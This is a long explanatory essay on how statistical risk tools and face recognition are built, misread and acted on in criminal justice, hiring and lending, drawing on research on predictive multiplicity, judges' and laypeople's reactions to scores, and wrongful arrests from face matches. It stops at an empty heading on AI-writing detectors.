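Data from Catalonia's prisons show how much reoffending rates can change. Staff there use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will commit a crime after release and return to prison for it. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that 44% of people released between 2010 and 2014 returned to prison for a new crime within five years, compared with 29% of people released in 2019. An official who applied the old rate to the 2019 group would have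 overstated its risk by about half. The figures do not show why the rate fell, and the pandemic began early in the 2019 group's follow-up period. RisCanvi's own main fault was underprediction, not overprediction, as it failed to flag 84% of the people in the 2019 group who returned to prison.

Such a tool is hard to keep up to date because recent data contain too many failures. A man who reoffends a month after leaving prison can enter the data almost at once, but one who never reoffends counts as a success only after five years. Singh and Castillo had this problem with the replacement models they built, because their training data for 2015 to 2018 included only people who had reoffended. One type of model wrongly flagged 26% of the non-reoffenders in its training data and 43% of the non-reoffenders released in 2019. Changed conditions and the lopsided training data may each explain part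 of that increase, but separating their effects would take a cleaner experiment.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

An agency usually buys or builds one model, and its staff never see what the alternatives would have predicted. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 people right. They agree about everybody if they make the same 20 mistakes, but if their mistakes do not overlap, they disagree about 40 people. The agency's choice of model then decides the result for those 40. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

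A pool of models can be used to measure it. If k out of K models flag a person, the chance that two models picked at random disagree about that person is:

2k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))

When 50 of 100 models flag someone, two models picked at random disagree about that person about half the time. They disagree 18% of the time when 90 models flag the person, and never when all 100 do.

Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scoring models for the Catalan prisons. All had similar accuracy on the training data and similar gaps in error rates between groups, but they gave quite different weights to the facts about an inmate. In the 2019 group, two models picked at random agreed on a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. For the remaining 30% or so, two random models disagreed roughly three times in ten. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

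*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes an approximate rule that independently trained models disagree about as often as they are wrong. Models in the Catalan pool disagreed less than this rule predicts, only 9% of the time, although the simple scoring models from which the pool grew were wrong about 35% of the 2019 cases. The pool's models were far from independent, because they shared training data and had to satisfy the same restrictions. Their agreement also doesn't prove that they are accurate, because models can make the same mistake.

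In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained 101 models on different resamples of a public dataset of COMPAS cases. For nearly a quarter of the people they tested, the models split almost evenly, so using any one model's prediction would have been like tossing a coin. The researchers built these models themselves, so the result does not mean that the commercial COMPAS tool gives random scores. They also used random forests, which are more sensitive to changes in the data than a short points-based score is.

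People near the cut-off are affected most because changing their predictions costs so little accuracy. Take someone with a 52% chance of the outcome. Predicting "yes" is right 52% of the time and predicting "no" is right 48% of the time, so a model that switches loses only 0.04 of a correct prediction on average. For a person with a 95% chance, the loss is 0.9. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* sums these losses. If p is each person's true probability and N is the number of people, then:

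loss of accuracy = (1/N) × the sum of |2p − 1| over everyone whose prediction changes

For 1,000 people, a loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy means 20 fewer correct predictions. That loss is enough to change the predictions for 500 people if each original prediction had a 52% chance of being correct, but for only 22 people if each had a 95% chance.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) used this approach to measure disagreement in three standard datasets. When models could be up to 2% less accurate than the best one, an average of 12% of predictions changed in a set of 1,000 German credit records, 7% in census data on income, and 5% in health records. These figures are closer to what is possible than to what an agency would see in practice, because the calculation includes every pattern of yes-or-no answers within the limit, even patterns that no normal training method would produce.

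Evidence is mixed on which groups bear more of this arbitrariness. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites 2023 research in which disagreement fell disproportionately on minority groups. But Cooper and colleagues found practically no difference by race in the COMPAS data, and more disagreement about men in the income data. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* also found more disagreement about the advantaged group in the income data, but more about the disadvantaged group in the credit and health data. In each case, the results depend on which group in the dataset has more members near the cut-off, because predictions near the cut-off could go either way.

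Attempts to make a model fairer can concentrate changed predictions in one group. In the German credit data, at an allowed loss of 0.4%, a randomly chosen model changed 6.2% of predictions for women and 5.1% for men. The model that equalised approval rates between the sexes changed 11.6% for women and 3.3% for men. Women were the smaller group, so each changed prediction moved their average more. Many of those changes presumably turned refusals into approvals, which few applicants would object to. Still, whether a particular woman near the approval threshold got a loan depended heavily on which of several defensible models the lender picked.

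Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any model in the pool produces, following the old legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Among people released in 2019, this rule wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the ordinary scoring model. It also missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the ordinary model. Whether that trade is worthwhile is a judgment about punishment and public safety that cannot be derived from the models.

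### From a group's rate to one person

Some psychologists have argued that group statistics are too imprecise to use on an individual at all. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Precision of Actuarial Risk Assessment Instruments*, examined two tools for predicting violence. They began with a standard formula for the 95% interval around a group's rate, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of people:

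(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Hart and his co-authors then set n to 1 to get an interval for a single person. For the man with a score of 4, the formula gives 33% to 39% when n is 950, the number of people in his group, and 3% to 91% when n is 1. From intervals this wide, they concluded that the tools could not estimate an individual's risk with any reasonable certainty.

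Douglas Mossman and Thomas Sellke criticised the calculation in a letter to the same journal, and the statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) judged the argument seriously mistaken in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. In the formula, n is the number of people whose outcomes went into the estimate. Setting n to 1 describes what the researchers would know if they had followed only one person, but they had followed hundreds. A sample of one can only give a rate of 0% or 100%, so it could not have produced a rate of 36%.

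The wide interval also comes from confusing a probability with an outcome. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even though any single toss will land either heads or tails. If this made the probability meaningless, doctors could not use survival rates and insurers could not set premiums.

The statisticians are right about the calculation. If a judge knows only a man's score, the rate for released people with that score is a reasonable estimate for him, with the same sampling error of a few points either way as for the group. But the psychologists' worry is still partly justified, because the man belongs to many groups at once. He is one of the people who scored 4, one of the thirty-year-olds who scored 4, and perhaps one of the people who scored 4 and have a steady job and a sister who will drive them to court. Those groups may have quite different rates, and there may be hardly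 any data on the narrowest. Equally accurate models disagree about people partly because each one, in effect, groups them differently.

So the 36% describes a group that someone chose, and a lawyer can fairly argue that it is the wrong group for her client. To do so, she needs to point to something relevant that the score leaves out, such as the job or the lift to court. It isn't enough to say that statistics never apply to individuals.

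## How misreading leads to unequal treatment

A tool can make mistakes equally often in two groups, and the people who use it can still treat those groups unequally. Judges may act on a false alarm or disregard it. They may also detain someone whom the tool correctly rated as low risk. Among people who would not have caused the predicted harm, the share who suffer an adverse decision anyway is:

wrongful adverse decisions = e × r + (1 − e) × o

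Here e is the model's false positive rate, r is how often deciders follow a false alarm, and o is how often they override a correct "low risk" rating.

Suppose the tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless people in both group A and group B. Judges detain 80% of the wrongly flagged people in group A and 60% of those in group B. They also detain 10% of the people correctly rated low-risk in group A and 5% of those in group B. Out of 1,000 harmless people in group A, judges detain 160 of the 200 flagged and 80 of the 800 cleared, which is 240 people, or 24%. Out of 1,000 in group B, they detain 120 of the flagged and 40 of the cleared, which is 160 people, or 16%.

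Half of this gap comes from staff overriding low-risk ratings. The override rates differ by only 5 points, but most harmless people are rated low-risk, so the difference affects many of them. An agency that checked only how its staff respond to warnings would miss this half of the gap.

If judges ignore the tool, they detain flagged and cleared people at the same rate, so r equals o and e drops out of the formula. Something like this seems to have happened in Pennsylvania, where *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a sentencing tool that took a decade to introduce had no effect on sentences.

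A misreading can also hurt one group more even when judges apply it equally to everyone. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 40% of harmless people in group A and 20% in group B, and judges detain half of those wrongly flagged in each group. If the judges then come to believe that "high risk" means "likely to offend" and start detaining 80%, the share of harmless people detained rises from 20% to 32% in group A and from 10% to 16% in group B. COMPAS had a far higher false positive rate for Black defendants, so this kind of mistake would fall mainly on them.

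When r and o do differ between groups, misreading may not be the reason. Suppose the man in Pierce County with a score of 4, which was associated with a 36% rate of new arrest, is Black. Three judges each detain people whose risk seems higher than the judge is willing to tolerate.

- Judge Adams tolerates a risk of 50%, but thinks that 4 out of 6 means a 67% chance.
- Judge Brown knows the rate is 36%, and tolerates 50% for white defendants but only 30% for Black defendants.
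- Judge Clark knows the rate is 36%, and tolerates 30% for everybody.

All three judges detain the defendant. Adams is ignorant, Brown is prejudiced and Clark is strict, and only Adams would decide differently after learning the local rate. If more Black defendants score 4 or above, Clark's rule may still have a disparate impact, meaning that it affects one group more, whatever the intention. Researchers could rarely tell from court records alone which kind of judge had made a decision, so they have turned to experiments.

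### Different reactions to the same score

The best-known early experiment, which Buyl and De Bie cite, is Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019). It used records of 47,141 people whom American courts had released before trial, including whether they had missed court or been arrested again. Green and Chen built a model from five facts: age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The model was well calibrated and about as accurate as the tools that courts use.

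They then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant estimated the risk for 25 defendants, in steps of ten percentage points, and earned more for accurate estimates. The profiles gave the five facts plus race and sex, which the model did not use. A random group of participants also saw the model's prediction. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated how far the prediction moved people:

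influence = (t − c) / (s − c)

The score's influence is (t − c) / (s − c), where s is the model's score, c is the average estimate from people who did not see it, and t is the average estimate from people who did. If the score is 50%, and people estimate 40% on average without it and 47% with it, its influence is 0.7.

When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The 95% interval for that difference ran from 0.02 to 0.25, so the true difference could be very small. Seeing a higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants.

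Participants also gave estimates above the score for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, and below it for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. Green and Chen call these unequal responses to the same tool "disparate interactions".

Some of this seems to have happened because participants didn't know what the score already included. When they departed from the score, the defendant's race had no significant effect of its own. They tended to estimate above the score for defendants who were young or had more arrests, convictions or missed court dates, all of which the model had already counted. If a man has six earlier arrests and a score of 40%, those arrests are part of the 40%, and adding ten points for them counts them twice. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so double-counting raised their estimates more.

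But race did directly affect how much a high score raised people's estimates, even after the researchers controlled for criminal record, and double-counting can't explain that effect.

At a 50% cut-off, participants who saw the score wrongly flagged 18.3% of harmless Black defendants and 9.0% of harmless white defendants. Disparate interactions don't explain this whole gap, because people who never saw the score also had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, as did the model itself. Seeing the score lowered people's false positive rate in both groups, closing about 39% of the distance to the model's rate, so participants would have done better still by copying the score.

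Participants were bad at judging when to depart from the model's predictions. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting scores for bail and lending in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. People's responses remained biased under all of them. Field studies of judges' overrides suggest that the problem also occurs outside online experiments. But the participants in these two experiments were laypeople who made predictions and could not detain anyone, so their departures from the score only resemble the r and o of the formula.

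### Poverty as an excuse and as a warning

In an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), 340 judges each read one of four versions of a drug case and were asked to choose a sentence of probation, jail or prison. In two versions, the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version for each man included the results of a risk assessment, which were the same for both. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reports how likely the judges were to send each man to jail or prison.

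| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The risk information turned a 14-point advantage for the poorer man into a 17-point disadvantage, a swing of roughly 30 points. If the judges were split evenly between the versions, about 85 saw each one, which gives the swing a margin of error of about 21 points. The swing is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

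Skeem and her colleagues think the risk assessment shifted the judges' attention from blame to the risk of reoffending. A judge who is considering blame may see poverty as a partial excuse for selling or using drugs, and think the technician has little excuse. If the judge is considering future crime, poverty may instead seem like a sign that the man will offend again.

They also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a higher risk for the poorer man. This would be a misreading, especially if the tool had already counted schooling and work, as some tools do. The two explanations are hard to separate because the judges only sentenced the man and were not asked how likely they thought he was to reoffend.

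The researchers chose a case that could reasonably end in probation or prison, where irrelevant facts can most influence a judge. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in court, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved, and that it may not occur with other crimes or low-risk defendants.

### Perceived risk and tolerated risk

Researchers have to measure both the risk people perceive and the risk they accept to find out which one a score changes. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, did this with 2,140 laypeople. About half considered bail cases, and the others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, a random quarter of participants estimated risk, and the rest made yes-or-no decisions about the same defendants or applicants. Only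 some participants in each role saw a model's predictions.

The researchers treated the average estimate for a defendant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. They avoided asking one person for both an estimate and a decision, because a question about risk would itself have made people think harder about risk. They then fitted a curve linking perceived risk to the chance of detention:

without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60x

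with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87x

Perceived risk, x, is measured in tens of percentage points, so 30% is x = 3. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of detention to the chance of release. At a perceived risk of 30%, the score cut the chance of detention from about 28% to 22%. At 60%, it raised the chance from about 70% to 79%. If the score had changed only people's estimates of risk, the two curves would have been the same.

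The curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%, so the change hurt people above that point and helped people below it. Participants who saw the score estimated the average risk at 41% for Black defendants and 36% for white defendants, so presumably more of the Black defendants were above 42%.

Green and Chen simulated the consequences for a larger set of cases. With the new curve, detention rates for Black and white defendants differed by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 if the score had changed only the estimates. The new curve lowered detention for both groups, but by less for Black defendants (3.0 points) than for white defendants (4.9 points). Reformers could disagree about whether this is a success, depending on whether they want fewer people in jail or a narrower racial gap.

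In the loan setting, the score made people stricter at almost every level of risk. It lowered the average estimate of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet the rejection rate hardly moved, from 22.1% to 23.1%. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection from people who had not seen the score and an 18.8% chance from people who had. The simulations put rejections 8.3 points above what they would have been if only the estimates had changed. (The loan data did not record race, so they can't show whether this widened a racial gap.)

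These participants became more like Judge Clark without noticing it. People who had seen the score gave risk more weight in their decisions, but after the task they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen report that their data rule out greater confidence in the estimates as the explanation, which could have justified the added weight. Teaching participants what the score means might not have helped, since their estimates had already become more accurate.

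A weakness of the method is that the perceived risks are averages from other participants, who may have seen the cases differently from the people who made the decisions. This is still the only experiment of this group that measures perceived and tolerated risk separately.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for what they call selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. Participants in the Netherlands assessed teachers after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher's work. In a study of 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which means a higher r for the minority in the formula.

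Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the algorithm neither created the bias nor removed it. The pattern did not appear in a third study, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the null result and needs its own test.

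Stereotypes mattered much less in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to shortlist men for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each set of five résumés had four from similarly qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one from an unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to choose three men. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

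Each participant first worked without advice and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which could be balanced or biased in either direction. The moderate levels of bias came from tests of three real language models. In an earlier University of Washington audit, such models had favoured white-associated names 85% of the time. The results for high-status jobs were:

| AI recommendations | Chance that participants picked more white men |
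|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 75% |
| White men only | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 25% |
| Non-white men only | 9% |

Participants followed biased recommendations about equally whether the bias matched common stereotypes or went against them. If prejudice had driven their choices, they should have resisted the recommendations that went against stereotypes. The researchers also measured participants' beliefs about race and status, using direct questions and an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to detect unconscious associations. Neither measure helped predict who would follow the AI. The inequality seems to have come from the recommendations, and participants passed it on by deferring to them.

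However, following the AI had no downside for the participants. The candidates were equally good and some had to be rejected, so participants could use a recommendation to break the tie. Each participant also saw only one set of extremely biased recommendations. Two white men on one shortlist are not evidence of discrimination, and only someone who saw many shortlists could have spotted the pattern. A recruiter who uses one tool for months has a better chance of noticing it.

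Doubting the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence either. When it recommended only non-white men for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white men. The researchers asked for these ratings at the end, so participants may have formed their doubts after making their choices.

The university's announcement, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reports that bias fell by 13% when participants took the implicit association test first. The paper's evidence is weaker than this suggests. Task order interacted with job status, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant. In the comparison of white and Asian men, the main change was that participants chose fewer Asian men for low-status jobs. Those choices are less stereotyped,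 but they disadvantage Asian men who apply for such jobs.

### Recruiters who corrected the list

Professional recruiters in Denmark did not simply pass on their tool's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the software listed 100 candidates. Recruiters could check the list before searching the database themselves, or skip it.

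The researchers divided the rate at which available women were contacted by the rate for available men, so 1 means parity. If Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699, or about 70 women for every 100 men if the database held equal numbers of each. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.854 when they checked it and then searched.

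The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 is the less reliable result, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy. The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. A recruiter looking for electricians will contact mostly men. If recruiters skipped the list more often for building work, their ratio without it would be lower even if the list had no effect.

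A comparison within the same vacancies avoids that problem. Where recruiters checked the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people they contacted had a ratio of 0.854. Part of the correction came from their choices within the list, which raised the ratio to 0.791, and part from their own searches afterwards, where it reached 0.876. The fairer selections did not seem to reduce candidates' interest, as the share of positive replies was almost unrelated to the ratio.

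Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they had little opportunity to favour or penalise women directly. The software may have learned its preferences from choices recruiters made when they could still see those details. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny led to fairer choices, because the ratio was higher among the candidates recruiters clicked on than among those they viewed, and higher still among those they contacted. They also suggest that recruiters may have wanted more diverse shortlists, though it is unclear how much recruiters could do about gender when they could not see it.

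In terms of the formula, the software treated men and women differently, and the recruiters' choices partly offset this. The recruiters were professionals with a search engine and many candidates, while the Washington participants had five résumés and four minutes. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences made people better at correcting a list.

### Telling ignorance from prejudice

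Two tests together would distinguish the three judges fairly well. In the first, researchers change only the person's group in each file. In the second, they use real files, in which groups differ in their records and scores, and tell some decision-makers what the score means and which facts it already includes.

| Cause of unequal decisions | Identical files, only the group changed | Real files, after an explanation of the score |
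|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (Adams) | No gap | Gap shrinks |
| Prejudice (Brown) | Gap | Gap mostly remains |
| Low tolerance of risk (Clark) | No gap | Gap remains, though estimates are accurate |

The judges in the sentencing experiment and the Dutch participants assessed near-identical files and still treated the groups differently, so double-counting a criminal record cannot fully explain the gap. The gap does not prove hostility either, because a judge might believe from crime statistics that poorer men reoffend more often and not realise that the score already reflects this. The same judge could then behave like both Judge Adams and Judge Brown, and explaining the score might remove only part of the gap.

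Green and Chen came closest to the second test in their study of different ways to present scores. One version explained which facts had raised or lowered a defendant's score, and participants still responded to scores in a biased way. This suggests that ignorance is not the only cause, though participants may have read the explanation without understanding it.

None of the experiments combined both tests with separate measures of how much risk people perceived and how much they would tolerate. Such an experiment would randomly assign participants to see the explanation or not, and to either estimate risk or make the decision. Until someone runs one with judges or caseworkers, nobody can say how much of the inequality better information would remove.

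A departure from a score does not always need correcting. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated what would have happened if judges had fully followed the state's risk tool. The largest change would have been relatively more imprisonment of people under 23. Young people do reoffend more, but a judge can know this and still think a nineteen-year-old deserves another chance.

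## Leads treated as proof: face recognition and AI-writing detectors

A bail score rates a defendant the police have already arrested, but police often use face-recognition software to find a suspect. A detective who misreads its output can therefore arrest someone with no connection to the crime.

### How a face search works

Suppose a bank camera films a woman cashing a stolen cheque, and a detective has one still from the video. Face recognition software converts her face into a template, a long string of numbers, and compares it with the template for every photo in a database, which may hold mugshots, driving-licence pictures or images from social media. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The software shows the detective the highest-scoring photos in order, and the detective decides which of these people, if any, is the woman at the bank.

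A similarity score measures how alike two templates are on one company's scale, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. These scales differ so much that Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, could not directly compare the scores of four commercial products. For each product, they first had to find the scores that photos of two different people exceed at set rates, such as once in a thousand or once in ten thousand comparisons. This rate is called the false match rate, and the score an operator chooses as the cut-off is called the threshold.

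According to Edakoth and colleagues, modern software can keep the false match rate below one in a million on good images while missing fewer than 1% of true matches. At a passport gate, where the software compares one traveller with one photo, that is excellent. A police search makes millions of comparisons:

expected false matches = faces in the database × false match rate = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

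| Faces searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | One in a million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

If the woman's own photo is among the ten million and scores above the threshold, the detective has about eleven names, ten of them wrong. If she isn't in the database, the detective has about ten names, all wrong. With a clear picture, the true match usually scores well above the rest, so the names are not equally likely. With a blurred still from a ceiling camera, that gap can disappear.

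Operators can raise the threshold for large searches, but they can also set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, however low the scores, so someone always ranks first. When Michigan State Police ran a search for Detroit detectives in a shoplifting case, the list had 243 images. The examiner chose the ninth, as *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) recounts. It was a photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, and Detroit police arrested him in January 2020. The report they worked from stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause to arrest.

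False matches are also more common for some demographic groups than others. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which reports tests by the US government's standards institute, found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. Some products had much smaller gaps. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) points out that even a small gap matters in a large search. In a database of a million faces, a false match rate of one in ten million gives a 10% chance of at least one false match, and doubling the rate raises that chance to 18%.

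In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published its tests of the software that police use to search custody photographs. At a low threshold, searches for white people who were not in the database returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. The Guardian reported that month that police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. This hindered investigations, but nobody can say how much without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct. The Home Office said it had bought a newer algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

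### Checking a face the software has picked

Police forces rely on a human reviewer to catch false matches, but these are hard to spot because the software selected the candidates, out of perhaps millions, for looking like the person in the picture.

Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people spot face recognition products' false matches. They showed 801 untrained volunteers twelve pairs of faces each. Three pairs showed the same person on different days, and nine showed different people whom one of four products had scored as similar. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but were less likely to catch those that would have passed a stricter threshold. They also caught some products' false matches more often than others', although the products were about equally accurate.

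So combining a stricter threshold with a human check may help less than an agency hopes, because raising the threshold removes the easy mistakes, which the reviewer was most likely to catch anyway, and leaves the hard ones. The experiment probably makes reviewers look a little worse than they are, because the researchers chose the highest-scoring wrong pairs in each band and used only 39 different pairs. On the other hand, the photos were of passport quality, and the volunteers did not know what the software had concluded.

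Experience on the job may not help much. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists drawn from a large database of passport photos. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The study used older software, so the error rates may be out of date. Longer lists also lead to more errors. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* describes an Australian study in which government face examiners found the right person less often, and picked a wrong one more often, as lists grew from 10 images towards 100, which is fewer than the 243 the Michigan examiner had.

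Being told an answer also affects how people compare faces. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments in which people saw pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. In all three, accuracy fell when the label was wrong. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found the same kind of influence among 376 volunteers, and it made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person. The Dutch experiments on teachers likewise found that advice from an algorithm and from an expert had similar effects. People may not be especially deferential to machines here, since any earlier answer seems to change how alike two faces look.

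Numerical scores have a less consistent effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's face with three candidates, who had randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, participants gave the candidate with the 98 an average of 4.2 and the one with the 84 an average of 3.2. But when asked to identify the robber, they chose the three about equally often. With only 110 choices to analyse, the study could have missed a moderate effect, such as a rise from a third to two-fifths for the top score.

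Those 110 choices are more worrying than the scores. The candidates were all lookalikes the researchers had found online, presumably innocent, yet only a quarter of participants answered "none of them". In a second task, the random details were biographical, and participants most often picked whichever man supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Many real systems display a candidate's record beside the photo.

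Hiding such details would be easy. Stewart and Kukucka report that some fingerprint examiners want software to remove the score and shuffle the list, after an experiment in which examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top. Police in Italy are sometimes told to disregard the similarity percentages on their screens, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. Following that instruction is harder than working without the numbers, since people often struggle to ignore something they have already seen.

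### From a match to an arrest

Many police departments have a rule that a face recognition match is only a lead. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) circulates a model policy under which face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause to arrest". According to the complaint in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar rule when its detective Ryan Kilmer investigated an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque. Kilmer identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as the suspect, allegedly from a face match alone, and Osorio went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

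Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Meredith held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argues that qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits, applies because Osorio has not shown a breach of clearly established law. The judge declined to grant immunity at this stage, when a court asks only whether the allegations would amount to a violation if true, so Osorio still has to prove them.

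The ruling also concerns the judge who approved the warrant. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got it if he had explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. A judge who signs a warrant usually sees the detective's account of the match, without the list, the scores or the size of the database. The judge also won't see a warning printed on the search report if the detective leaves it out.

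Robert Dillon's case is a harder test of the police rule, because officers did look for a second piece of evidence. Someone had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police ran a grainy image through a face-recognition system, which returned Dillon, a 52-year-old man living more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, as a possible match. Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, reported in 2025 that the software had rated the match at 93%. That figure is a similarity score, but people can easily take it to mean a 7% chance of a mistake. Officers then showed a witness an array of photos that included Dillon's, obtained a warrant and, according to the ACLU of Florida, arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

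Dillon sued two sheriff's offices, the Jacksonville Beach police and individual officers in June 2026. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), alleges that the false match tainted the photo array. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) also accuses the police of concealing evidence that Dillon could not have committed the crime. No court had tested these allegations when his lawyers made them.

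The complaint about the array is logically sound, however the court rules on the rest of the case. In a fair array of six photos, a witness who remembers nothing will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But the software found this suspect by searching a huge database for someone who looks like the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit fairly well is therefore likely to choose the suspect, and the closer the resemblance, the more certain the witness will be. The identification seems to confirm the software's match independently, but it mostly reflects the same resemblance the software measured.

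This kind of confirmation can still protect officers in court. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking and held her for about ten hours. A face search had produced her name, and the victim had then picked out her photo. Police policy already treated a match as only a lead. Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025, partly because the arresting officer did not know the facial recognition was flawed, a finding reported in SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*.

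In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit agreed that its police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a photo lineup that follows directly from one. Police would also need independent evidence from something other than a face, such as phone location or a receipt. According to ID Tech, a committee of New Jersey lawmakers has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

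Nobody knows how often face recognition searches lead to wrongful arrests. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* gives a count in its title, but there is no public total of searches to compare it with, and the count leaves out people who plead guilty or never learn about the search. The harm from a single error is better documented. Maryland police obtained a warrant for Kimberlee Williams after software flagged her as a "possible match" to a bank-fraud suspect. She had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*.

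### What an AI-writing score means

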